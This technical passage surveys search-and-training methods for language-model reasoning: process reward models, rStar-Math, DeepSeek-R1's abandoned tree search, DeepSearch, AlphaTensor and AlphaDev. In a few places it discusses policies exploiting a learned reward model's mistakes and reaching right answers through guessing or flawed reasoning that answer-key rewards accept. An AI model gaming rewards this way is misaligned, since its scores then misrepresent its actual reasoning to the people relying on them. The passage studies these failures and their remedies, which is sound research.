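A process reward model is a network that scores steps directly, so the search doesn't need to complete the solution to score each one. Its training labels can come from people, from another language model or from completions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the three sources by how well each reward model located the first error in a solution and how often it picked a right answer from eight solutions.

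| Source of the labels | Training examples | Locating the first error (F1) | Picking from eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests, so a reward model can be good at picking right answers without being good at recognising wrong reasoning. A majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three. The researchers then kept only the examples where the completions and the judge gave the same location for the first error. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting model located errors about as well as the one trained on all of the judge's labels.

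ReST-MCTS\* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) takes its labels from the search tree. A step counts as correct if some branch below it reaches the right answer. The training value also reflects progress, so the values in a four-step solution without mistakes are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A wrong third step would lower the value from 0.5 to 0.33.

After two rounds of self-training, the average score over three benchmarks rose for all three models tested. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, one model rose from 20.8% to 34.3%, but the other two fell, from 29.3% to 24.4% and from 25.2% to 23.9%. The gain on MATH may come mostly from learning the format, since that model already reached 30.0% without self-training when its prompt included a few worked examples.

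rStar-Math uses the remaining option, which is to learn from pairs of better and worse steps. Completions may be too noisy to show whether a step deserves a score of 0.6 or 0.7, but they can still separate a good step from a bad one.

### How rStar-Math searches

Each step in rStar-Math is a piece of Python code with the reasoning written as a comment. The system runs the new code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the step if the program fails. Running the code avoids arithmetic errors the model would otherwise make and catches steps that use undefined quantities. It can't catch a wrong approach, because code that solves the wrong equation still runs.

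The search samples eight candidate steps at a time and follows the one with the highest

Q(s) + c · √(ln N(parent) / N(s))

where N counts visits and c is 2. This is UCT, the older rule without a prior, so the policy influences the search only through the steps it samples. Each rollout continues until the solution has a final answer. A right answer adds 1 to the total of every step on the path, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and Q(s) is the total divided by the number of visits. A step on seven successful and three failed rollouts therefore has a Q of 0.4.

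From these values, Guan and colleagues train a process preference model. For each step, they take the two candidates with the highest Q that led to right answers and the two with the lowest Q that led to wrong ones. Except at the final step, all four continue the same partial solution. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the model's scores for the better and the worse step, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Scores lie between −1 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the better step leads by the maximum of 2. A problem whose solutions are all right or all wrong yields no pairs.

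The policy learns from complete solutions. For every solved problem, Guan and colleagues select the two correct solutions with the highest average Q and train the base model to reproduce them. They start from the original base model again in each round.

### Four rounds and the unsolved problems

The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved none of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, so Guan and colleagues ran the first round of searches with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model. The small model therefore learned from a much larger one in this round, although they describe rStar-Math as working without distillation from superior models. From the third round on, the preference model also gave every new step a starting score, which provided some guidance for the search before any rollout had passed through that step.

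| Round | Models guiding the search | Olympiad-level problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 21.0% | 60.2% |
| 2 | Policy from round 1 | 56.0% | 66.6% |
| 3 | Policy and preference model from round 2 | 62.2% | 77.9% |
| 4 | Policy and preference model from round 3 | 80.6% | 90.3% |

rStar-Math attempts all 747,000 problems in every round, so a problem left unsolved in one round enters the training data once a later search solves it. It normally runs 16 rollouts per problem, and 16 more if none succeeds. In round 4, it gives unsolved problems another 64 rollouts and then up to 128, with twice as many candidates per step. If each rollout independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 15% with 16 rollouts and 72% with 128. The jump in round 4 therefore reflects more search as well as better models.

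Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved and found that 19 had wrong answers in the key. Many of these were synthetic problems, which GPT-4 had written and answered. A wrong key is dangerous in this loop because any solution that matches it is wrong, and more search makes a match more likely. As a precaution, they removed synthetic problems on which fewer than half of the solutions were right. But this also removes sound synthetic problems that the model rarely solves, and the model could learn the most from searching on those.

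Generating the data took about two weeks on 80 H100 graphics processors in the first round, three days on 60 older A100s in each of the next two, and a week in the last.

### What remains without search

The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter policy alone and with search. With search, the system generates eight solutions per MATH problem and 16 per AIME problem, and the preference model selects one. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

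| Policy | MATH, alone | MATH, with search | AIME 2024, alone | AIME 2024, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.8% | – | 0.0% | – |
| Round 1 | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Round 2 | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| Round 3 | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Round 4 | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

Without search, the final policy keeps 19.6 of the 30.6 points gained on MATH and about half of the gain on AIME. After round 2, scores without search rose faster than scores with search, which is what distillation should produce.

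The preference model contributed more to the scores with search than the later policies did. The round-1 policy reached 87.0% on MATH and 43.3% on AIME when Guan and colleagues combined it with the final preference model. Replacing that policy with the final one added only 2.4 points on MATH and 6.7 on AIME. In contrast, Reaper-1 solved only two fewer problems without its value predictions. One reason for the difference is that Lean can check whether a proof is complete, whereas rStar-Math has no answer key during a test and depends on the preference model to choose among its solutions.

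Scoring individual steps mattered more than learning from pairs. A reward model trained to predict the Q values directly reached 88.2% on MATH and 46.7% on AIME, which is 1.2 points lower on MATH and one fewer AIME problem than the preference model. A reward model that scored only finished solutions, used to pick the best of several samples, reached 82.6% and 26.7%.

Search also produced better training data than sampling, unlike in TS-LLM's experiment on easier problems. The base model reached 78.4% on MATH after training on solutions from the search, 73.4% after training on the best-rated of 32 samples, and 72.4% after training on randomly chosen correct samples. The corresponding AIME scores were 26.7%, 13.3% and 10.0%.

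When rStar-Math appeared, its MATH score was close to that of OpenAI's o1-mini, but newer models of similar size do better without tree search. In tests by Molfetta and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, scored 94.4% on MATH and 73.1% on AIME 2024. rStar-Math's search also takes a lot of compute, generating about 15,700 tokens for each AIME solution, or roughly 250,000 for the 16 solutions to one problem.

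### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The main weakness of all these systems is that an answer key accepts a right answer however the model got it. This weakness is worst on problems the model rarely solves. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in 1,000 attempts on average. If a model truly solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and guesses the rest of the time, about 91% of its right answers are guesses. With 128 attempts, it has a 12% chance of at least one lucky guess. Searching longer on the hardest problems can therefore add bad solutions to the training data faster than good ones.

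Measured rates are lower than in this example but still substantial. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 26.28% of a base model's correct answers contained flawed reasoning. A language model judge found flaws in 8% of correct answers after ordinary GRPO training from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rStar-Math also used as a base model. The two figures come from separate measurements, so the size of the drop is approximate, but they give no sign that rewarding only the final answer made the reasoning worse.

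Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They found flawed solutions with right answers for every model, benchmark and search method they tried, and neither more sampling nor MCTS substantially reduced the share of such solutions. Pass@k was affected most, because a single lucky attempt counts as a success. Language models, including GPT-4o, were also poor at detecting the flaws.

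On olympiad problems, *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found that most of the flawed solutions people annotated involved logical fallacies or guessing. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), also on olympiad problems, found that models often reach a final answer by trial and error or by generalising from a few small cases. Running the code, as rStar-Math does, would not catch either method, because a program that tries small cases runs without errors. Selecting solutions by average Q may help more, since a step that reaches the right answer only by luck usually fails on other rollouts. The evidence that selecting this way improves the reasoning is indirect, because it comes from the accuracy of the models trained on the selected solutions.

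Other remedies change which solutions the model trains on, or how training rewards them. *Beyond Correctness* scores the reasoning separately from the answer and trains only on solutions where the two scores agree. With this filter, 6% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for ordinary GRPO. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) grades the reasoning against a rubric to catch solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. Both methods need a judge of reasoning, which can make mistakes. Formal proof avoids this problem, but only if someone has correctly translated the problem statement into formal language.

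### Search records from board games

Another way to avoid unreliable labels is to search in a domain with exact rules and then train a language model on the results. Molfetta and colleagues did this in Self-Play Search Distillation, using Connect Four and three other small board games.

1. For each game, they train a MuZero-style player by self-play.
2. The player runs 50 simulations for each move and records the chosen move, the alternatives, their estimated values and the likely continuations.
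3. A program replays each record in the game and discards it if the position or the chosen move doesn't check out.
4. The program turns the record into text. It compares the chosen move with the most-visited alternative if replay or the search's values show a clear enough difference, and describes only what happened in the replay.
5. The language model writes its own answers to positions from the games. A frozen copy of the model, which can also see the record, gives probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model towards them.

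The game player stays fixed while the language model learns, and the language model never guides a search. The method therefore distils search results without the expert iteration loop.

The training data contains no mathematics, but Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. Its win rate on games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the training with moves from a rule-based bot that does no search.

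| Model | Before training | Rule-following bot | Search records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The bot accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points Qwen3-4B-Base gained, leaving 2.7 for the search records. Molfetta and colleagues list only one training seed, so that difference could partly be chance. The other three models, which had already been trained further after pretraining, gained little or nothing. The base model probably learned mostly to work through a problem in order and finish with an answer in the required format, which the rule-following bot's examples could teach almost as well as the search records.

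## DeepSeek-R1: a failed attempt at tree search and the explanations since

In January 2025, the month rStar-Math appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried a similar loop of search and training and abandoned it. It instead used ordinary reinforcement learning on complete sampled answers to train its language model DeepSeek-R1 to reason.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the model, describes the attempt in an appendix on unsuccessful approaches. The method followed AlphaGo and AlphaZero:

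1. The researchers prompted the model to mark the steps of its reasoning with tags, which divided each answer into parts that a search could branch on.
2. MCTS looked for answers to a collection of problems, guided by a value model trained beforehand.
3. The resulting pairs of problems and answers trained both the policy and the value model, and the loop started again.

The researchers give two reasons for the failure. The first is that text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion continuations of just two tokens. The researchers limited how far the search could expand each node, which sometimes left the model stuck in a local optimum, a line of reasoning that looked better than the nearby alternatives but didn't lead to a solution.

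The second reason is that the researchers found it hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps finely enough. Without a better value model, the loop couldn't keep improving. They did find that search with a pretrained value model can improve answers at test time.

The account is three paragraphs long and doesn't give scores, the number of simulations, the expansion limit or the size of either model. The researchers add that their failure doesn't mean the method can't work. The failure is also hard to interpret because the attempt dates from the early stages of the project. In the project's initial phase, DeepSeek was using models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't produce meaningful gains on AIME with those models either. If the researchers tried MCTS on them, search may not have been the main problem.

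### Why sampling was enough

DeepSeek then trained a 671-billion-parameter base model with GRPO, sampling 16 complete answers to each problem. The reward came only from fixed rules that checked the format and either checked the final answer or ran the code against tests. The researchers avoided learned reward models because the policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Over 10,400 training steps, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

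If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, which was the starting score, all 16 answers in a group fail only 6.6% of the time. So if DeepSeek's training problems were about as hard as AIME problems, most groups contained a success, and DeepSeek didn't need search to find its first solutions. Its failed attempt at tree search is therefore weak evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

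Sampling is also easy to spread over many machines because the samples don't depend on each other. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time. A tree search uses the result of one simulation to choose the next, which limits how many simulations can run at once. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists this as a weakness of some tree searches. It also cites work in which tree search took more than ten times the resources of greedy decoding, which writes a single answer by always taking the most probable token.

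### Backtracking inside one answer

A long answer can partly replace a search tree. As DeepSeek's training went on, the model's answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its steps, abandoned lines of reasoning and tried others. The earlier text stays in the model's context, so later attempts can take into account why earlier ones failed.

If the model could identify the first wrong step after each failed attempt at the ten-step proof, it could rule out that option. With ten equally likely options at each step, it would make an average of 4.5 mistakes per step, so it would need about 46 attempts instead of ten billion. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) derives the general result that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with depth if they are independent, but only polynomially if the model learns from earlier failures. It confirms this on random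 trees with one correct path. In these tests, the experimenters provided the feedback about mistakes. A language model has to find its own mistakes, which is the same difficulty that arises with a value function.

Switching to a new approach after a failure doesn't always help either. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) works out when it does. Suppose there are three approaches to a problem, of which one works half the time and the others never work, and the model starts with the good one 40% of the time. If it makes two attempts with the same approach, it succeeds 30% of the time. If it always switches at random after a failure, it succeeds 35% of the time. In this example, switching stops helping once the model starts with the good approach at least half the time. Choraria and colleagues didn't test this on real models, because a "wait" in the text can introduce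 either a new approach or more of the same one.

In DeepSeek's own tests, long answers did better than many short ones. On contest problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 but hardly raised its score. But these are different models with different training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of backtracking.

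Search could also improve on long answers. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems at pass@1 and 90.0% at pass@64, so a single answer sometimes fails on a problem that the model can solve in 64 attempts. The DeepSeek-R1 researchers suggest that MCTS could complement long reasoning.

### When refining beats sampling

DeepSeek's first explanation was that limiting the search left it in local optima. Choraria and colleagues analyse the underlying choice between trying many approaches and refining a few. They group a problem's possible solutions by approach, such as induction or direct calculation. A search limited to N samples uses a fraction α of them to look for approaches and the rest to refine the best one found.

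Let p be the chance that a sample succeeds with the best approach, and p̄ the average chance over all samples. Refining does at least as well as independent sampling if

α ≤ 1 − log(1 − p̄) / log(1 − p)

The search also has to find the best approach. If a fraction f of the samples use it, and the search may miss it with probability at most η, then

α ≥ log(1/η) / (N · log(1/(1 − f)))

Suppose N is 100, the best approach appears in 5% of samples and works 20% of the time, and no other approach works. The average success rate is then 1%. The first condition allows up to 95 exploratory samples, and the second requires at least 45 for a 90% chance of finding the approach. With 45 exploratory samples, the search solves the problem about 90% of the time, compared with 63% for independent sampling.

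Refining helps when one approach is much better than the rest. Suppose instead that the best approach works 2% of the time and all the others 1.5%. Under the first condition, the search can use only 23 samples to explore, but it still needs 45 to find the best approach. Even if it finds that approach, the chance that at least one of the remaining 55 samples succeeds is 67%, compared with 78% for 100 independent samples.

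A search needs about 230 samples for a 90% chance of finding an approach that turns up 1% of the time, and about 2,300 for one that turns up 0.1% of the time. Refinement can't reduce the number of samples needed, because it begins only after the search has found the approach.

The analysis favours search by assuming that it identifies the best approach as soon as it appears, which would require an excellent value function. But it also puts search at a disadvantage by assuming that exploratory samples never solve the problem. That is reasonable if the samples are only short openings, as in the experiments below. If they are complete attempts, some will succeed, and the first condition is too strict.

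Choraria and colleagues tested eight versions of three language models on 1,024 very hard mathematics problems. Their search generated 32 short openings, kept the six that differed most, and used the rest of its budget to refine them. One variant of the search started new branches at words where the model had been uncertain, and the other prompted the model to criticise its failed solution and try again. The table shows how many problems each method solved within a budget of 16 attempts.

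| Model | Independent samples | Branching at uncertain words | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B, instruction-tuned | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B, reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruction-tuned | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
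| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, post-trained | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

Choraria and colleagues conclude that refinement helps post-trained models, whose answers vary less, but harms base models, which lose more by giving up variety. The base version of OLMo-3 is an exception and improved with both methods. Token limits may also explain some of the gains, because the post-trained Nemotron model often ran out of tokens, which lowered its score with independent samples.

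They also tried search during training, on the base and post-trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training raised the base model's accuracy from 10% to 27%, while training with search raised it to only 16%. The post-trained model reached 61% with ordinary training and 59% with search. They hadn't tuned the search for training, but the base model's result resembles DeepSeek's experience.

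### DeepSearch: tree search without a value model

DeepSeek's second explanation was the difficulty of training a value model. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking all its values from finished answers. Each step in its tree is up to 256 tokens long, and each expansion samples eight candidates. A finished solution scores +1 or −1 against the answer key, and every step on the path receives a share of that score that grows with its position. Step 5 of 20 receives a quarter of the score. Once a step has led to a right answer, later failures can't lower its value.

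Their search is also less likely to get stuck in a local optimum because, much like Levin tree search, it compares all unexpanded steps in the whole tree and picks the one with the highest score. A step's score depends mainly on the value of the step before it, with a small bonus for depth.

If a batch of new solutions contains no correct answer, DeepSearch selects the incorrect solution that the model was most confident about and uses it as a negative example in training. Choosing an incorrect solution at random instead lowered the final average score from 62.95% to 62.09%. DeepSearch also stores the correct solutions it finds, so it doesn't have to search for them again.

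Wu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had nearly stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They compared DeepSearch with continued training by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They averaged scores over six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

| Further training | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.70% |
| DAPO, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
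| DAPO, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08% |
| DAPO, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

With about the same compute, DeepSearch gained 1.25 points and DAPO gained 0.08, and DAPO didn't catch up even with almost six times as much. This is good evidence that search can help after ordinary training has levelled off, but the gain is small. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more AIME problem raises the average by about 0.56 points. Wu and colleagues also report only one score per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

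Their first version, a more basic combination of MCTS and reinforcement learning, scored 60.27%, lower than the model scored without further training. Better rules for assigning credit to steps raised this to 62.32%, and comparing steps across the whole tree added the rest of the gain. A simple version of tree search can thus fail where a refined one works, which might also explain DeepSeek's failure.

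The search is slow. On very hard problems, one tree took an average of 189 iterations of 5.7 seconds each, or about 18 minutes.

### Counting ideas instead of wordings

A third explanation, which DeepSeek didn't mention, is that the search wastes effort exploring the same idea in different words. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this with learned counts.

Their method uses coin flips to estimate how many times the search has visited each of the model's internal states. On each visit, it flips 20 coins, records them as +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict them from the state. Because the flips are random, the best possible prediction for each coin is the average of its flips so far in that state. That average is +1 or −1 after one visit and tends toward 0 as visits accumulate. After n visits, the average squared prediction is about 1/n, so its inverse estimates n. Similar internal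 states get similar predictions, so a visit to one branch can raise the estimated count of another.

In one geometry problem, the learned counts were 11.8 and 12.5 for two branches that continued the same algebra. A third branch, which used a different theorem, had a count of 8.5 and therefore got a larger exploration bonus.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods for training two models that could run code while solving problems. One method, MERCI, adds a reward for unfamiliar reasoning to DAPO. It uses the same kind of coin-flip estimate but no tree, so including it helps separate the effect of the estimate from that of the search. The table shows average accuracy on five contest benchmarks, with independent samples and with standard MCTS at test time.

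| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, sampling | Qwen2.5-7B, MCTS | Qwen3-4B, sampling | Qwen3-4B, MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.6% | 27.5% | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| DAPO with MERCI | 23.5% | 28.1% | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Standard MCTS | 22.3% | 27.8% | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| MCTS with learned counts | 24.3% | 29.0% | 54.0% | 63.8% |

The sampling columns show what the policy itself learned. Training with standard MCTS improved on DAPO by only 0.7 and 1.3 points. Learned counts raised the improvement to 2.6 and 2.0 points, but MERCI achieved most of that without a tree. All runs had 100 training steps, but they may not have used equal compute.

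The larger gains came from search at test time. Also using learned counts in that search raised the scores to 32.8% and 66.5%. This fits DeepSeek's observation that search improves answers more easily than it improves the model.

It is less clear that the learned counts work by recognising repeated ideas. They correlate only weakly with similarity of meaning, at 0.25 to 0.36. After 16 extra updates on one branch, the counts rose by 5.5% on average for other branches with the same idea and fell by 3.2% for branches with different ideas. These changes are in the expected direction, but the rise should be much larger if the counts fully reflected shared ideas.

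The method also uses the counts to choose which solutions to train on, favoring unfamiliar ones. With this selection but ordinary visit counts in the search, Qwen2.5-7B reached 30.6%, which accounts for more than half of the total gain over standard MCTS. Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing from the selection alone.

### Problems with no sampled successes

None of these experiments compares search with sampling at equal compute on problems the model never solves by sampling. Choraria and colleagues used hard problems, but 16 independent samples solved between 50% and 93% of them, depending on the model.

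DeepSearch comes closest. Wu and colleagues trained only on problems where all four direct samples had failed. There were 13,658 of these in the first round, and by the second, the search had found correct answers to 765 of them. By the fifth round, training had reduced the set to 8,723 problems, and the search had found correct answers to 2,894 of those.

A problem that a model fails four times may still be solvable by sampling, however. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails four times in a row 66% of the time, but 22 samples would give it a 90% chance of solving the problem at least once. Wu and colleagues didn't report how many of the 13,658 problems ordinary sampling would have solved with as much compute as the search. Some of the right answers may also have come from wrong reasoning, since only the final answer counted.

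Prakash and Buvanesh did start from a success rate of zero, and they recommend that other researchers test their own methods this way. But they did not try tree search, and they leave open whether their results on graphs carry over to mathematics or programming. The method that worked for them, adding easier problems, also requires a model that can already solve some of those problems.

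## AlphaTensor and AlphaDev: finding faster algorithms

A search for a faster algorithm has no answer key, and nobody knows how good the best algorithm is or whether any improvement exists. But a computer can check each candidate and measure how good it is, which is enough for the loop of search and training. Google DeepMind applied this loop to matrix multiplication with AlphaTensor and to sorting with AlphaDev.

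### Strassen's seven multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications of single numbers. If we number the entries of each matrix from 1 to 4, row by row, the product C has entries such as c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄, and each of the four entries takes two multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven:

- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
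- m₂ = (a₃ + a₄) b₁
- m₃ = a₁ (b₂ − b₄)
- m₄ = a₄ (b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂) b₄
- m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The entries of C are c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₃ = m₂ + m₄ and c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For example, m₃ + m₅ expands to a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄, and the two middle terms cancel. The method saves a multiplication because five of the seven products contribute to two entries each.

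Strassen's method needs more additions, but the entries can themselves be large matrices, which take much less computation to add than to multiply. Applying the method twice gives the product of two 4×4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes such methods with a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2×2 matrices, the array is 4×4×4. Position (i, j, k) holds a 1 if aᵢbⱼ is a term in cₖ and a 0 if not, so the array contains eight 1s.

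One multiplication corresponds to a simple term built from three lists of numbers, u, v and w. Its value at position (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. For m₃, the lists are

- u = (1, 0, 0, 0), which selects a₁,
- v = (0, 1, 0, −1), which selects b₂ − b₄, and
- w = (0, 1, 0, 1), because m₃ contributes to c₂ and c₄.

Strassen's seven terms add up exactly to the array. Any way of writing the array as a sum of R such terms gives an algorithm with R multiplications. Finding the smallest R is NP-hard for tensors in general, and the minimum was unknown even for 3×3 matrices when AlphaTensor was published.

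### Playing with terms

AlphaTensor plays a single-player game that starts from the array. On each move it chooses a term, and the game subtracts that term from what is left. If only zeros remain, the chosen terms are a correct algorithm. Every move lowers the score by one point, so shorter algorithms score higher. The game stops after 125 moves, with a further penalty for the number of terms the remaining array might still need. Failed games can therefore have different scores, unlike failed proofs.

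A move for 4×4 matrices consists of 48 numbers, each an integer from −2 to 2. That gives about 3.6 × 10³³ possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go. The policy therefore samples 32 moves at each new state, and PUCT uses each move's share of the samples as its prior. The search runs 200 simulations per move early in training and 800 later. The order of the terms doesn't affect their sum, so the search merges branches that lead to the same array.

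AlphaTensor trains its policy on visit counts, as AlphaZero does. Its value function predicts a range of possible final scores, and the search uses the average of the top quarter. This optimistic estimate suits a game with no opponent and no randomness, where a single good result is enough.

### Problems built from their solutions

With so many possible moves, an untrained policy would hardly ever sample a useful one, so Fawzi and colleagues generate examples with known solutions. Splitting an array into terms is hard but adding terms together is easy, so their program adds up random terms to make a new array whose solution it already has. Scrambling a solved Rubik's Cube creates practice problems in the same way. AlphaTensor learns from each known solution by imitating its terms one at a time.

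The researchers generated five million of these problems, which made up 90% of the training data for the first 10,000 steps and 25% after that. After those first steps, another 70% came from AlphaTensor's own games and the remaining 5% from its best games so far.

The generated solutions are imperfect training data because they have different properties from real matrix multiplication and some use more terms than necessary. *OpenTensor* (2024), a reproduction of AlphaTensor, found redundant terms in more than 70% of its generated arrays. A network trained only on such data always overestimated how many terms an array needed.

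AlphaTensor also trains on the target array rewritten in different bases. A change of basis does not change the minimum number of terms, and any solution can be converted back to the original basis. The researchers used about 100,000 random bases. A success in any one of them was enough, so a policy that failed in the original basis had many other chances to find a solution.

To measure what each component contributes, Fawzi and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the search for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic:

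| Version | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Without generated problems | 64 |
| Without its own games | 60 |
| Without changes of basis | 58 |
| Without random reordering and sign changes of the network's input | 53 |
| Without extra training on the best games | 52 |
| Full system | 49 |

Without the generated problems, AlphaTensor did no better than the schoolbook method. Training only on those problems wasn't enough either, even with tree search afterwards. The policy learns to split arrays at all from the generated problems, then adapts to the arrays that matter by training on its own games. The table gives one result per version, so the small differences near the bottom may be partly due to chance.

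Smaller matrices also served as a curriculum. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and the only numbers are 0 and 1, an agent trained on many matrix sizes found a 4×4 algorithm with 47 multiplications. An agent trained only on 4×4 matrices got no lower than 49. The researchers then gave a new agent solutions for two smaller cases, 3×3 times 3×4 and 3×4 times 4×4. It quickly rediscovered the 47-multiplication algorithm, but not when given solutions for only one of the two cases.

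### What AlphaTensor found

The algorithm with 47 multiplications was the first improvement on Strassen's 49 for 4×4 matrices in modular arithmetic. It doesn't carry over directly to ordinary numbers. Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert their 47-multiplication algorithms by changing some of the 1s to −1s, but a logic solver proved that no choice of signs works. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 for this size, though it found more than 14,000 essentially different algorithms with 49 multiplications.

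AlphaTensor improved on known results for other matrix sizes. It reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Combining small algorithms into larger ones improved the best known results for more than 70 sizes, with dimensions up to 12.

The researchers also noticed a pattern in AlphaTensor's solutions for multiplying a small n × n skew-symmetric matrix (one that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped) by a list of n numbers. They proved that the pattern generalises to every n and needs about n²/2 multiplications, half as many as earlier methods.

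Fewer multiplications don't always mean a faster program, because additions and memory access also take time. In a separate experiment, the researchers therefore added measured running time to the reward. On a Google TPU, the resulting algorithm multiplied 8,192 by 8,192 matrices 10.3% faster than the standard method, compared with 6.6% faster for Strassen's method applied twice. Both use 49 block multiplications. AlphaTensor's version has more additions, but the compiler can combine them more efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one kind of chip worked less well on another.

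Like AlphaZero, AlphaTensor used most of its hardware to generate games, with 1,600 TPU workers generating them and 64 TPU cores training the network. A run took about a week.

### AlphaEvolve: evolving programs instead

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a later Google DeepMind system that found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting in 56 years. It also improved the best known results for 13 other matrix sizes.

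AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). For matrix multiplication, the programs were methods of searching for algorithms. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve started from a minimal skeleton and, over 15 mutations, designed much of a numerical optimiser, which then found the algorithms.

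This loop has no distillation step, so its improvements accumulate in the collection of programs, whereas AlphaTensor's policy and value function improve with training. An experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues on GPU code suggests that training can improve this kind of search, though the experiment didn't involve matrix multiplication.

AlphaEvolve and AlphaTensor differed in more than their search methods, so AlphaEvolve's success doesn't show that evolution is a better search method than MCTS. AlphaEvolve had a pretrained language model that could write optimisation code, and it could use complex coefficients, whereas AlphaTensor could use only whole numbers from −2 to 2. Fawzi and colleagues had warned that fixing the allowed values in advance could exclude efficient algorithms. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* listed 4×4 matrix multiplication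 with 47 or fewer multiplications over the complex numbers as an open problem.

### AlphaDev: sorting one instruction at a time

Programs that sort long lists repeatedly call short routines that sort just a few elements. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used AlphaDev, an extension of AlphaZero, to write such routines in assembly language. Each assembly instruction corresponds closely to a single processor operation.

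Each move adds one instruction to the program, such as copying a value or comparing two values. AlphaDev then runs the unfinished program on test inputs. The network receives the program and the resulting contents of memory. The reward depends on how the outputs compare with the correct ones. Results on many inputs can reveal partial progress, though a single wrong instruction can ruin the program.

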